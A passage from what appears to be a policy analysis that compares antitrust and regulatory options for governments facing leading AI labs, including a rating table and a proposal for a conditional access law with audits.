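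Waiting makes most sense for access orders and break-ups, because a mistaken one can do serious harm. It makes much less sense to delay reporting requirements, because without that information a government won't know when to act.

### Comparing the options

The ratings below are rough judgements about an American or European government starting at the end of 2026.

| Option | Speed | Information needed | Reach into internal deployment | Risk of error |
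|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential facilities case | 5 to 8 years to a first decision | Very high | Possible in theory, hard to win | High if the order deters research or leads to a leak |
| Interim order | Months | Moderate | Very little | Low for restoring a service, high for sharing a secret |
| Utility regulation | Years to pass a law | Very high for prices, moderate for equal treatment | Only if the law covers it | High, because it binds every lab |
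| Digital Markets Act | About 19 months for a listed service | Moderate | None at present | Moderate |
| Structural separation | Years | Very high | Little, if it separates only applications | Very high and hard to reverse |
| Merger review | Months to about 18 months | High, but the companies supply much of it | None without a deal | Moderate |
| Public computing | 1 to 3 years | Low | None | Low, mostly wasted money |
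| Mandatory reporting | About a year under existing US powers | Low | Good view, no access | Low |
| Waiting | Immediate | None | None | Low if leads stay short, very high if one compounds |

An interim order or a neutrality law would usually work better than an essential facilities case for a start-up that has lost a service. No option in the table is both quick and likely to succeed for a rival that wants a lab's unreleased system.

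A legislature could shorten the wait by passing an access law now that would take effect only under set conditions. For example, the law might apply if reports showed that agents did nearly all of one lab's research and that its lead over rivals with similar computing power had grown for three model generations in a row. The legislature could settle who would qualify for access, how a regulator would set the price and what security measures a recipient would need while the labs still had similar capabilities. But a lab near the threshold would have a strong reason to under-report its progress or keep a few people in the process for appearances, so auditors would need access to its records from the start.
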